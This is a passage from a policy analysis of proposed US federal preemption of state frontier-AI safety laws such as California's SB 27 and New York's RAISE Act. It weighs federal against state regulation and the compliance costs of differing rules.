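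Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which a federal law barred states from doing. Likewise, a state could not save a rule about training by presenting it as a rule about sales. Bullock thinks the override would almost certainly apply to a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might apply to many laws on chatbots for children.

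The draft would also block new state laws. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, states could not enforce laws like SB 27 until July 2030. The first federal assessments would be due by July 2028, six months after Illinois's audits would have begun. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written.

### Which government should decide

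One argument for federal rules is that federal agencies have far more experience than states in writing detailed technical regulations. Illinois's law, for example, does not explicitly let any agency write rules for its audits. The International Center for Law and Economics wants Congress to override state laws on the design and training of models, as it did with state laws on airlines. OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026).

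States reply that they are acting because Congress has not, and *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) likewise describes state legislatures as filling the gap. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that state laws be overridden without any federal requirement for safety plans or independent checks. Such an override would leave large developers with almost no specific duties. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended the proposal partly by warning of "woke" state laws, including New York's RAISE Act. Congress has resisted a broad override before, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

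CSIS argues that federal law can draw on what states learn by trying different rules. Illinois added audits to California's approach, for example, and the federal draft would add licences and more frequent assessments. A broad three-year override of state laws would stop these experiments while the technology is changing quickly. Bullock would accept a narrower trade, in which Congress overrode only state laws on subjects the new federal law covered. That seems the best compromise, since developers would get one set of rules and states could still act where Congress had not.

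### What differing rules cost

Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The Reason Foundation warns that the problem will grow if five or ten more states write their own definitions. A Michigan bill, for example, bases its threshold only on spending, regardless of computing power. It would apply to a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on a single model.

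Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with the three state laws, or of the differences between them. The Reason Foundation gives no figure. The estimate in the previous section, based on METR's staffing, put a thorough outside assessment at about $1.5 million a year per company. If the three states each required a separate assessment, the total would be about $4.5 million a year, or 0.9 percent of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. If all three accepted the same assessment, that cost would fall by two-thirds.

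The existing laws are similar enough to avoid most duplication. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes them as a coherent regime with shared definitions and expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. An incident report that meets New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's normal 15-day deadline. All three laws let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

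If every developer follows the strictest state's rules, that state makes policy for the whole country. SB 27 could slow the development of models that people in Texas and Ohio use, even though they have no vote in California. This is a better argument for a federal law than the cost of paperwork, but it supports only a law that replaces state safety rules with national ones.
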